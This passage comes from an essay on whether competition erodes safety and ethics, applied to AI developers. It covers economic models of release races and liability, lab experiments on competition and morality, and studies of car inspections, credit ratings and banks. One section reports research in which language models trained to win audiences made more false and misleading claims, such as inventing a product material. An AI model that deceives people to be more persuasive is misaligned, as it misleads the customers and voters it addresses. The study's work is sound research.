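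Dewatripont and Tirole describe this as two effects that cancel out. Competition means that cutting corners attracts more customers, but it also lowers prices, so each of those customers is worth less. In their notation, a company raises its standard, *a*, until

α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*).

The left side is the value the company places on a slightly higher standard, where *W* is the benefit to society per sale and α is how much the company cares about that benefit. On the right side, *c*′ is the extra production cost and *φ*′ is how much less customers would pay. Neither side includes the number of competitors or how easily customers switch.

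This result doesn't mean that standards will be high. A company that cares little about harm will be careless both as a monopolist and as one of ten competitors. Standards depend on how much everyone involved cares, because staff may accept lower pay to work for a responsible company and investors may accept lower returns. If a safeguard costs $4 per customer, a company will adopt it if customers would pay $2 for it, staff would give up $1.50 in wages and managers would give up $1 in profit. This supports Amodei's claim that recruits can raise a developer's standards, though it doesn't show how large the effect is.

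Shleifer's shoemaker seems to contradict the result. *The Morality of Markets* assumes that a dollar matters as much to a poor company as to a rich one, so falling profits don't make a company's owner less ethical. In their earlier paper, Dewatripont and Tirole drop this assumption. They find that falling prices make a supplier keener on money but also reduce what he can earn by attracting customers unethically, so he could become more or less ethical overall.

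The result also requires that companies care about harm in proportion to its amount, that prices can change freely, and that the cost of higher standards rises in proportion to sales. The last assumption is doubtful for AI, because a test before release costs the same however many users a model has. A $50 million test costs 50 cents per user for a developer with 100 million users, but $5 per user for one with 10 million. Managers willing to spend up to $1 per user would run the test only at the larger developer. Dividing the same users among more developers could therefore reduce testing even if prices can change freely.

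*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025), a direct reply published in *Mathematical Social Sciences*, argues that markets transmit people's moral values imperfectly, which leads to too few moral actions, and that competition drives out the most ethical suppliers. Dewatripont and Tirole accept a version of the second point, since their main result no longer holds when a company can't lower its price without losing money.

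### Fixed prices, hidden conduct and unequal companies

When prices are fixed, the effect of competition depends on what customers want. Doctors who all receive the same fee can't compete on price, so they may compete by prescribing the opioids that some patients ask for. More competition then lowers standards. But if customers care about the harm and can see it, companies with fixed prices compete by behaving better, and more competition raises standards.

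Many internet services have a fixed price of zero. Dewatripont and Tirole point out that search engines and social networks can earn so much from advertising and data that they would like to pay people to use them, but bots would collect the money. The services therefore have to attract users in other ways, including ways that harm users or other people.

Like a social network, a free chatbot can't compete by lowering its price, so its developer might make it more flattering or less willing to refuse requests. But every answer uses costly computing power, so a free user is valuable only if they bring in advertising revenue, useful data or a later subscription. The pressure to please free users may therefore be weaker than it is for a social network.

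In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, customers are "socially irresponsible" if higher standards make them buy less. The term covers customers who mean no harm, such as a biology student who switches chatbots because a filter keeps blocking her homework.

Customers who care about testing have less influence on developers when they can't easily tell whether a model was tested. If they would pay $4 more for a well-tested model but have only a one-in-four chance of learning whether the developer tested it, the developer can expect to gain $1 per customer from testing. A company interested only in profit won't run a test that costs $2 per customer. If an outside laboratory raised that chance to three in four, the expected gain would be $3 and the company would run the test. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model with flexible prices, greater visibility raises standards in this way, but adding competitors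 does not.

Competition can also lower standards when some companies care more about ethics than others. An ethical company has higher costs or a less attractive product, so it has to accept a smaller profit. As competition becomes intense, profits shrink towards zero and the company can no longer afford its higher standards. All companies then move towards the standard of the least ethical profit-making one. Even in an industry made up entirely of nonprofits, standards would fall if one such company entered. That company's standard still reflects what its customers, staff and investors want, so it isn't necessarily very low.

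The most reckless company also sets the level of risk for everyone in Polborn's model, but here the careful companies match it because they would otherwise go broke. AI developers can delay this for as long as investors cover their losses, but even investors who expect large profits later may not pay for higher standards indefinitely.

### Releasing a model now or testing it first

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, companies choose a standard but not a release date. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study how two companies choose, over two periods, between releasing an AI model immediately and testing it first.

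In the first period, each company either releases its model or tests it. Tests never flag a safe model as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one. If a company releases its model, everyone learns by the end of the period whether it is safe. An unsafe model causes damage, and the company withdraws it.

In the second period, a company that waited decides whether to release its model. It knows the result of its own test and whether its rival's model turned out to be safe. The companies use similar technology, so their models are likely to be either both safe or both unsafe. A company that released a safe model first keeps more than half of the market even if its rival releases one later.

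#### How much of the harm a company should pay for

Before they introduce a rival, Choi and colleagues ask how much liability would make a single company's interests match society's. If *D* is the total harm from an unsafe model and customers gain *C* times as much as the company does from a safe one, the right liability is

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*).

If customers gain three times the developer's profit, for example, the developer should pay for a quarter of the harm. Suppose a safe model would bring its developer $1 billion and its customers $3 billion, while an unsafe one would cause $40 billion of harm. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model is unsafe, society can expect to gain $3.8 billion and lose $2 billion, so an immediate release is better than none. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to gain only $0.95 billion and lose $2 billion, so it would not release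 the model. If it had to pay for a quarter of the harm, or $10 billion, its expected loss would fall to $0.5 billion and it would release the model. If the chance that the model is unsafe were 10 percent, both society and the developer would expect a net loss from an immediate release.

The formula works only if the company can pay its share, which no developer could do after a large enough disaster.

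Choi and colleagues also find that a single company may skip testing. If the two periods matter equally and tests catch fewer than half of unsafe models, the company either releases its model immediately or never does. Releasing the model earns money and settles whether it is safe, which a poor test can't do. This finding depends on the assumption that a company can withdraw an unsafe model before it does further damage, which isn't true of an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

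#### Racing from fear of missing out

Liability that is set correctly for a single company may be too low once it has a rival. Suppose that tests are perfect and that the two companies' models are either both safe or, with a 10 percent chance, both unsafe. The whole market earns 100 in each period, and a company that served all of it with an unsafe model would owe 1,000. Competition aside, releasing an untested model loses money on average, because the expected earnings are 90 and the expected liability is 100.

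If the company that releases first keeps 60 percent of the market, each company can expect the following total payoffs:

| Expected payoff to a company | Its rival releases now | Its rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| It releases now | 40 | 44 |
| It tests first | 36 | 45 |

A company does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is testing a model before release or releasing it now. Both companies may therefore release untested models, although each would earn more if both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and a believable promise to wait could prevent it.

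A larger advantage from going first makes the race harder to avoid. If the first company to release keeps 65 percent of the market, releasing now is better whatever the rival does. If it keeps only 55 percent, testing is better whatever the rival does. A change of a few percentage points in market share is enough to move both companies from testing to releasing immediately, even though the danger and the liability are the same.

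The fear of missing out in this example depends on the assumption that a company's liability is proportional to its number of customers, which may not hold for AI. When both companies release unsafe models, each serves half the market and pays half as much, so an early release is less risky if the rival does it too. If each company had to pay the full 1,000 however many customers it had, releasing alongside a rival would give it an expected loss of 10, and both companies would test. Halving the liability makes sense for bad advice, since a chatbot with fewer users gives less of it. It makes less sense for a model that helps one terrorist, since the harm from an attack doesn't depend on how many other customers the company has.

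#### Three outcomes as danger rises

Competition can also make companies delay a release longer than is best for their own profits. When tests are poor, releasing a model reveals much more than testing it does, and both companies might gain if one of them released first. But each would prefer the other to take the risk, particularly if the models are so similar that one company's failure would reveal a fault in the other's model.

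Choi and colleagues find that the kind of mistake changes as the danger rises. They give figures for a version in which both periods matter equally and a company's liability equals one period's profit. If the first company keeps 75 percent of the market, their formulas give these ranges:

| Chance that a model is unsafe | Possible effect of competition |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | Both companies release too early |
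| 60–73% | Too few companies release early |
| Above 73% | None, since neither would release early anyway |

The mistakes in the first two rows happen only for some combinations of test quality and similarity between the models. Choi and colleagues also assume here that companies avoid a race driven by fear when both would be better off waiting. Without this assumption, early releases are more common and can also happen in the middle range. The percentages are very high because the liability is low. A company with more to lose would hesitate at a much lower level of danger.

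"Too early" and "too few" here are relative to what would maximise the two companies' combined profits. If an unsafe AI model would do enormous harm to others and both periods matter equally, society would want neither company to release early, so the shortage of early releases in the middle range is no loss to society. At a 30 percent chance of danger, both companies would release immediately, whether they were rivals or partners. This doesn't count as a harmful effect of competition in the economic model, but it could be disastrous for everyone else. The cause would be low liability, so removing the rivalry wouldn't help.

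### Application companies and their AI supplier

Companies can also make a model safer by spending more on its training, an option Choi and colleagues leave out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published in October 2026, examines this spending in a supply chain where one developer provides a language model to several application companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot.

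The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add its own safety training before competing with the others for customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, only the agency's reputation suffers.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from the others. This benefits that agency but mostly shifts customers within the industry, so the agencies invest more in safety than they would if they were maximising their combined profits.

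We can calculate the size of this effect from the paper's formulas if we assume that doubling the training data halves the number of accidents, that the agencies offer fairly similar services (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and that the developer contributes little itself. With two agencies, each has about 1.3 times as much safety training as would maximise their combined profits, and with five, about 1.9 times. But each of the five has about 20 percent less safety training than each of the two, because it serves fewer customers and so gains less from preventing accidents. Competition can therefore push companies above the level of safety the industry would choose while lowering the actual amount.

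The developer, by contrast, may invest too little in safety training, even when the agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more. The training benefits all the agencies, but the developer receives only the share of that benefit that it can win in fee negotiations. It invests more if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges per use, because per-use fees discourage agencies from using the model and leave less profit to share.

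These results are encouraging for everyday reliability. Thousands of competing businesses have reason to demand AI systems that don't embarrass them. But the main theoretical model has only one developer, so it doesn't show how rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic affects either company. By design, it also excludes catastrophic risks and focuses on smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

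### If customers punish haste

The two-developer game from the previous section can show how strongly customers would have to penalize haste to stop a race. In the original game, haste was always the better choice. In this version, customers dislike haste, so a hasty winner whose AI turns out to be safe gets only 70 instead of 100. Everything else stays the same.

| Expected payoff to a developer | Its rival is careful | Its rival is hasty |
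|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| It is hasty | 44.8 | 28 |

If both developers are careful, neither now has a reason to become hasty, since doing so alone would give it 44.8 instead of 47.5. But two hasty developers have no reason to change either, because one that became careful alone would get 19 instead of 28. Customers can therefore keep careful developers careful more easily than they can end a race that has begun.

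Customers have to cut a hasty winner's prize by about 26 percent to keep two careful developers careful, and by more than 52 percent to make a hasty developer become careful while its rival stays hasty. Even the smaller cut may be hard to achieve. If customers notice haste only half the time, cutting the prize from 100 to 70 when they notice lowers the average prize only to 85, and haste is again the better choice against a careful rival. To prevent this, customers would have to cut the prize by more than half whenever they noticed haste.

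The penalty also has to be larger when speed gives a larger advantage. If a hasty developer beats a careful one 90 percent of the time instead of 80, its expected payoff against that rival is 50.4 even when customers cut its prize to 70. If both developers are hasty, customers who want to punish them may have no careful competitor to switch to.

### Which conditions AI developers face

Competition can give the same developer opposite incentives for different kinds of harm, depending on who sees the harm and who suffers it. It should make the developer careful about a coding agent that deletes clients' files, but not about a model that helps a criminal make a weapon, unless the developer is liable for the victims' losses.

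How much a developer gains by being first is less clear. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a lasting lead. Users supply data that improves the model, a good model helps its developer build the next one, and customers may not want to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. They also cite economists who think the advantage from data may be small when learning from it soon levels off. Leads in sales have been short so far, though a lead in self-improving AI might last longer.

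Shared technology can increase the danger in two ways. When two companies' models are similar, both are more likely to have a safe product, which makes a head start more valuable. If hospitals and banks all rely on a few similar models, one flaw could also disrupt many of them at once. But developers with similar models can also learn more from a rival's accident, as long as the rival reveals what went wrong and the accident is small enough to leave time to fix the problem.

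## Do people behave less ethically when they compete?

Competition can fill an industry with careless people without making anyone more careless, because scrupulous managers may resign and scrupulous companies may go broke. A separate question is whether the same person behaves worse when competing. If people do, replacing an AI company's leaders would achieve little while the rivalry continued. Experiments can test this by choosing at random who competes, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

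### Forty-five experiments on one question

Huber, Dreber and colleagues ran the largest test, reported in *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). They invited research teams to design online experiments in which one group competed and another did not. They randomly picked 50 of the 95 teams that submitted a design, and 45 of those delivered working software. In January 2022, 18,123 people took part, about 400 in each experiment.

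The designs varied widely. In one experiment, people solved puzzles for five minutes, reported their own scores and earned 10 pence for each answer they said was correct. Those in the competing group earned another 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen rival, and the researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another, groups of 25 competed for a £10 bonus by positioning sliders on a screen, and each person then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. Lying helped people win the puzzle contest, but the amount they gave to charity didn't affect who won the slider contest.

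On average, competition made conduct slightly worse. The pooled effect was a Cohen's *d* of −0.086, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The effect is less than half of 0.2, the value researchers usually call small.

If conduct follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100. If half of all people would cross some ethical line without a rival, about 53 percent would cross it with one. The same shift has a proportionally larger effect on extreme conduct. If 1 percent of people would cross a line without a rival, about 1.25 percent would cross it with one, an increase of a quarter. But a bell curve may not describe such extremes well.

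The individual experiments disagreed much more than chance can explain. Seven gave at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened conduct, two that it improved conduct, and 36 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single experiment could easily find an effect anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308. Even with unlimited participants, the range would still be −0.415 to 0.246, because the designs measure different effects. The estimates imply that competition improves conduct in roughly three designs out of ten. The result of a single experiment may therefore reflect its design more than the general effect of competition.

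Nobody knows which features of an experiment's design matter most. Shleifer's argument about cost-cutting misconduct suggests that competition should do more harm when bad conduct helps people win. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the 26 designs in which the measured conduct affected who won and the other 19, but 45 designs are too few to detect a moderate difference.

There is also reason to suspect that the true average is even smaller. The harmful effect appeared in the half of the designs that other teams had rated lower for quality, but not clearly in the better half. In four designs, people dropped out of the competing and non-competing groups at different rates, and adjusting for this reduces the effect to −0.066. The study is good evidence that a little rivalry doesn't make most people behave much less ethically. But its participants were strangers competing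 online for small sums, so it is weak evidence about executives competing for billions of dollars.

### The price of a mouse

A much more famous experiment, Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), seemed to find a large effect. Participants chose between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have been killed. The researchers bought and looked after the ones participants saved.

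In the first group, 124 people each decided alone, and 46 percent accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less. In the second, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In this group, 72 percent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. The third group traded in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, and 76 percent of sellers were willing to accept that amount, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

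Most of the increase came from moving people into a two-person bargain, where the seller had no competitor. Adding rival sellers raised the share by only about four percentage points. Prices did fall steeply in the larger market. Ordinary undercutting may explain some of that drop, though Falk and Szech found only small differences between the settings when the choice was morally neutral.

Breyer and Weimann (2013) soon argued, in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, that the results should be interpreted in the opposite way. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) raised a more damaging objection. They noticed that people who decided alone had chosen once, while those who bargained in pairs had played ten rounds. Falk and Szech had counted the lowest price each seller would accept in any round, so the sellers had ten chances to give in.

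Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Their participants could either take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or let the researchers donate 60 francs to fund surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the share of participants willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
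| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But the market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same. Repetition made a significant difference, even when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead of the lowest. They suggest that people may feel a good choice in one round entitles them to a worse one in another.

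This undermines the claim that markets corrupt people. But AI developers repeatedly decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and if they behave like these participants, repetition alone could lower their standards, even without a rival. The study tested only bargaining pairs, so it doesn't show what happens in a market with many sellers.

### If buyers can pay to avoid the harm

Every sale in the mouse experiment caused harm, so sellers could not compete by offering a less harmful product. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling and Weber (2013) created a market with a harmless alternative. In each round, six sellers offered products to five buyers. Both products were worth 50 units to a buyer, but one cost an outsider 60 units, and the harmless one cost the seller 10 units more to make.

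About 44 percent of purchases were of the harmless product, and this share stayed fairly stable over 24 rounds. If everyone cared only about money, buyers would always have chosen the harmful product. Buyers paid extra for the harmless product, about 5 units by the final rounds, so buyers and sellers each bore roughly half of its extra cost.

Bartling and Weber then tested the effect of more competition by raising the number of sellers from six to eight. Prices fell, and the harmless share rose to 54 percent, though the increase was not statistically significant. They suggest that lower prices left buyers with more money to spend on avoiding harm. In a related laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that raising buyers' incomes increased the share of responsible purchases. This fits Shleifer's view that richer societies spend more on ethical conduct.

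When buyers had to click a button to learn which product was harmless, they did so 73 percent of the time if clicking was free and 42 percent if it cost one unit. The harmless product's share was about 40 percent in both cases. These buyers could get perfect information almost instantly, but people who buy AI models can't.

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) reported in the published version of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* that responsible behaviour persisted in the market, and this main finding has held up reasonably well. FORRT's database of replications lists one successful replication, a 2019 study that also found people were only slightly less responsible when the harm was spread over many victims. If this applies to AI, spreading harm thinly may do less to weaken buyers' sense of responsibility than to make the harm difficult for courts to address.

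Each seller in the experiment could sell only one product per round, so sellers could lose a sale, but none could take the whole market by moving first. The experiment therefore resembles ordinary competition for customers and provides little evidence about an AI race for a single prize.

### Fairness in market societies

Studies of whole societies seem to support the doux commerce thesis that trade makes people milder. According to Bartling and Weber, a 2010 study by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people in communities that bought more of their food, instead of producing it themselves, shared money more equally in experimental games. The economist Benjamin Enke found that pre-industrial societies with more trade had more folklore about trust and helping others.

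These studies measure exposure to markets, not competition. A village that buys most of its food from a single shop is highly exposed to the market, but its shopkeeper has no rival. People may learn over generations to treat strangers fairly because they need them as customers, yet cut corners when a competitor threatens their business. The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible.

The studies also differ in whose treatment they measure. Henrich's games mostly test whether people are fair to someone they are dealing with, while the experiments by Falk and Szech and by Bartling and Weber measure harm to an outsider. The comparisons between societies are correlations, so trade may have made people fairer, or fairer people may have found it easier to trade.

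### A race with safe and unsafe moves

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han imitated an AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and asked each to run a fictional technology company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

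The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a player who chose unsafe development in half of the rounds under the 60 percent maximum would face a 30 percent risk. The main analysis covers 172 pairs.

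Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

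The rules help to explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. If a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose safely, each can expect 59 units. If one player instead makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 units under the 90 percent maximum, or 103 under the 60 percent maximum. Even a tiny lead is enough to win, and one unsafe choice adds little risk under either maximum. But if both players always choose unsafely under the 90 percent maximum, each can expect less than 7 units.

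The group with a 10 percent maximum, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. This suggests that people respond to risk when the difference in risk is large enough, but the difference in behavior was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the players' backgrounds. They also tested the three groups in different months. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so some of the difference in behavior may come from who took part.

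The results that gave the study its title came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the data are collected. The clearest result was that people tended to copy a rival's unsafe choice. In one version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development more than doubled after the rival had just done so. When Fernández Domingos and Han used the statistical model they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier overall, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

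The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, those further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead made, if anything, more unsafe choices.

Even if falling behind does lead to unsafe choices, the game's rules could explain why. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could take the higher payment for unsafe development at almost no risk. An AI company in second place faces more risk, because its model can still cause an accident and lead to a lawsuit.

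Every participant had exactly one rival, so the study can't show whether competition makes people less ethical. The risk also fell entirely on the player who took it, so an unsafe choice might have been reckless but endangered nobody else.

### Language models that compete for an audience

Competition could also affect how AI models themselves behave. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over customers, voters or social media users.

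Each model wrote two messages about the same product, political candidate or news story. Twenty people simulated by another language model chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like its winning message. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. Another AI model checked its later messages for false or harmful content.

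The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem for the two models, Qwen and Llama, before and after the version that used the audience's reasons.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| False election claims | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
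| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| False claims on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Most of the problems became more common, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou emphasise that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6 percent, but that figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while Llama's rate fell.

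The training made the models more persuasive. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. But false claims weren't always necessary. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age and income. The trained models won at least as often overall, and again used more misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric. On average, though, false election claims did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

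The main problem with El and Zou's study is that it compared trained models with untrained ones and had no group that learned to please an audience without competition. During training, each message competed only with another message from the same model, and a monopolist could just as easily train a model this way to sell more of its product. The study is therefore decent evidence that rewarding a model for persuasion can make it less truthful, but not that rivalry between companies is the cause.

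The simulated customers also had no way to punish a lie. They never received the watch case, so they couldn't discover that it was made of something else, return it or leave a bad review. The argument that markets encourage honesty relies on customers punishing lies, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims and so reduce the problem.

Developers can limit such training on their own systems. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

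### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would vary the number of rivals and make outsiders bear the harm. Each participant could run a company that is developing a product and choose how long to test it. Longer testing would find more faults, and each fault left at release would cost a charity real money.

Researchers would assign companies at random to three groups. The first would have no rival and no deadline. The second would have no rival but would lose most of their earnings if they released after a hidden date. The third would face one or four human rivals, and the second group's hidden dates would match the times at which those rivals released their products, so that both groups gained equally from speed. If these two groups tested for the same length of time, but less than the first, the reward for speed would explain the difference. If the third group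 tested even less than the second, rivalry itself would be changing people's conduct.

The experiment would also need to vary how much the winner takes and whether customers can see how long a company tested. People who trust markets should expect rivalry to lengthen testing when customers can see it, while those who fear a race should expect testing to shrink when the winner takes nearly everything, even if customers can see it.

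A single comparison would need about 4,200 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Huber and colleagues found. Several teams would also have to design their own versions, since one design could give an unrepresentative answer.

A similar comparison could fix the main weakness of *Moloch's Bargain*. Researchers could train one copy of a model on customers' ratings of a single seller and another on customers' choices between rival sellers, then compare how often the two copies lied once both were equally persuasive.

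None of this would show how people inside AI companies behave. To study that, researchers could ask staff who approve releases to judge realistic safety reports, after telling a randomly chosen half of the staff that a competitor will launch next week. Participants may be more careful in a study than at work, but they would at least be the people who make such decisions.

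## Did competition make other industries less safe or less honest?

Laboratory experiments use strangers and small sums, while other industries offer evidence about real companies. In several industries, economists can compare places or periods with more and fewer rivals. The results vary a great deal between industries, and often between studies of the same industry.

### Car inspections in New York

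New York State requires regular emissions tests and licenses private garages to do them. The state also fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the years studied, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. Garages make most of their money from repairs, and drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

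*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. After adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and area, it found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each additional rival turned slightly more than one in every hundred failures into a pass. The first rival had about three times this average effect.

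A difference in the rules for older and newer cars suggests that cheating, rather than better-maintained cars in busy areas, explains the higher pass rates. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules let cars from model year 2000 or earlier take the test with two indicators unready but allowed newer cars only one, which made cheating harder for newer cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Newer cars also have fewer faults to hide, but a slightly stricter test may have been enough to remove the effect of competition.

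Garages also responded most to rivals when they had the most to lose. New garages, 40 percent of which closed within a year, responded about four times as strongly as established ones. Competition made no clear difference to the results of luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less often.

Another of Bennett and colleagues' checks is less convincing. They looked at 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. These garages were not more lenient when other garages were nearby, but their pass rates were about 0.8 points lower for each one, which suggests that location affects the results in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for.

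Competition probably explains only a small part of the fraud. Earlier studies of older tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages in 2010, and as a result revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Car manufacturers may respond to competition similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition partly by how many similar models a buyer could choose from. As with the garages, most of the harm from the extra pollution fell on people who had no part in the sale.

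### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating agency grades companies and their bonds on how likely they are to repay, from AAA down to D. The company being rated usually pays for the rating, and investors can read it for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the American market. Then a third, Fitch, grew through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

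*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses Fitch's uneven growth across industries to study the two older rating agencies. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' average rating rose by about a fifth of a notch, equivalent to one company in five moving from A− to A. Comparing each company only with itself over time reduced the effect to about a ninth of a notch.

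The higher ratings also seem to have been worse at separating safe companies from risky ones; otherwise they would have done little harm. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as "junk" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults equally well in both settings, so defaults had probably not become harder to predict.

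Becker and Milbourn explain this by treating accuracy as an investment in reputation. An agency that disappoints a client with an honest grade today profits later, when investors still trust its ratings. A new rival reduces the profit the agency can expect from that trust. The profit is also slow to arrive because many bonds are first rated ten or twenty years before they mature.

These findings are disputed. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch might, for example, have gained most in industries that would have received better ratings anyway. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share alone, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

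Studies of other kinds of debt are inconclusive. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) reports that, after the financial crisis, new agencies rated complex securities higher than the established agencies did. It also found suggestive evidence that the established agencies became more generous. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

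The effect of a new rival may depend on who pays it. Egan-Jones, a credit rating agency, charges investors instead of the companies it rates. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to the company's credit risk after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Xia attributes this to S&P's greater concern for its reputation.

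Investor-paid agencies aren't necessarily better at rating. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, while Fitch's were similar to Egan-Jones's or worse. Egan-Jones may have improved S&P's ratings mainly by giving investors something to compare them with.

Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research in which competition improved stock analysts' work. Investors pay indirectly for the analysts' forecasts they use, and they can check a short-term forecast much sooner than a rating on a twenty-year bond.

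### Banks with something to lose

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition leads banks to take more risks by making their charters less valuable. A charter is a bank's licence to operate, and it is worth a lot when the bank has few rivals and can expect steady profits. The owners lose those profits if the bank fails, so they have a reason to be careful.

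Suppose a bank's owners can take a gamble that is equally likely to earn them $30 million or to ruin the bank. If the gamble fails, they lose the bank's charter, and depositors or the government cover the other losses. The owners will refuse if the charter is worth $100 million, but they will accept if new rivals have reduced its value to $20 million.

Keeley wanted to explain why serious trouble began in American banking in the early 1980s, although the government had insured deposits for about fifty years. The working paper *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988) tests whether banks took more risk as their charters lost value, using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. The evidence supported this explanation, but inflation, new regulations and changes in technology also affected banks in the same period.

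Competition can also make banks safer by changing how borrowers behave. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and de Nicoló argue that a bank with few rivals can charge borrowers more interest. A business that owes more needs a higher return to make a profit, so its owner may choose a riskier project, and more loans go bad. By this argument, competition makes loans safer by lowering interest rates. Boyd and de Nicoló called the existing evidence "mixed". Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal later studied about 2,500 American banks and 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (2007), and found that banks facing more competition were less likely to fail.

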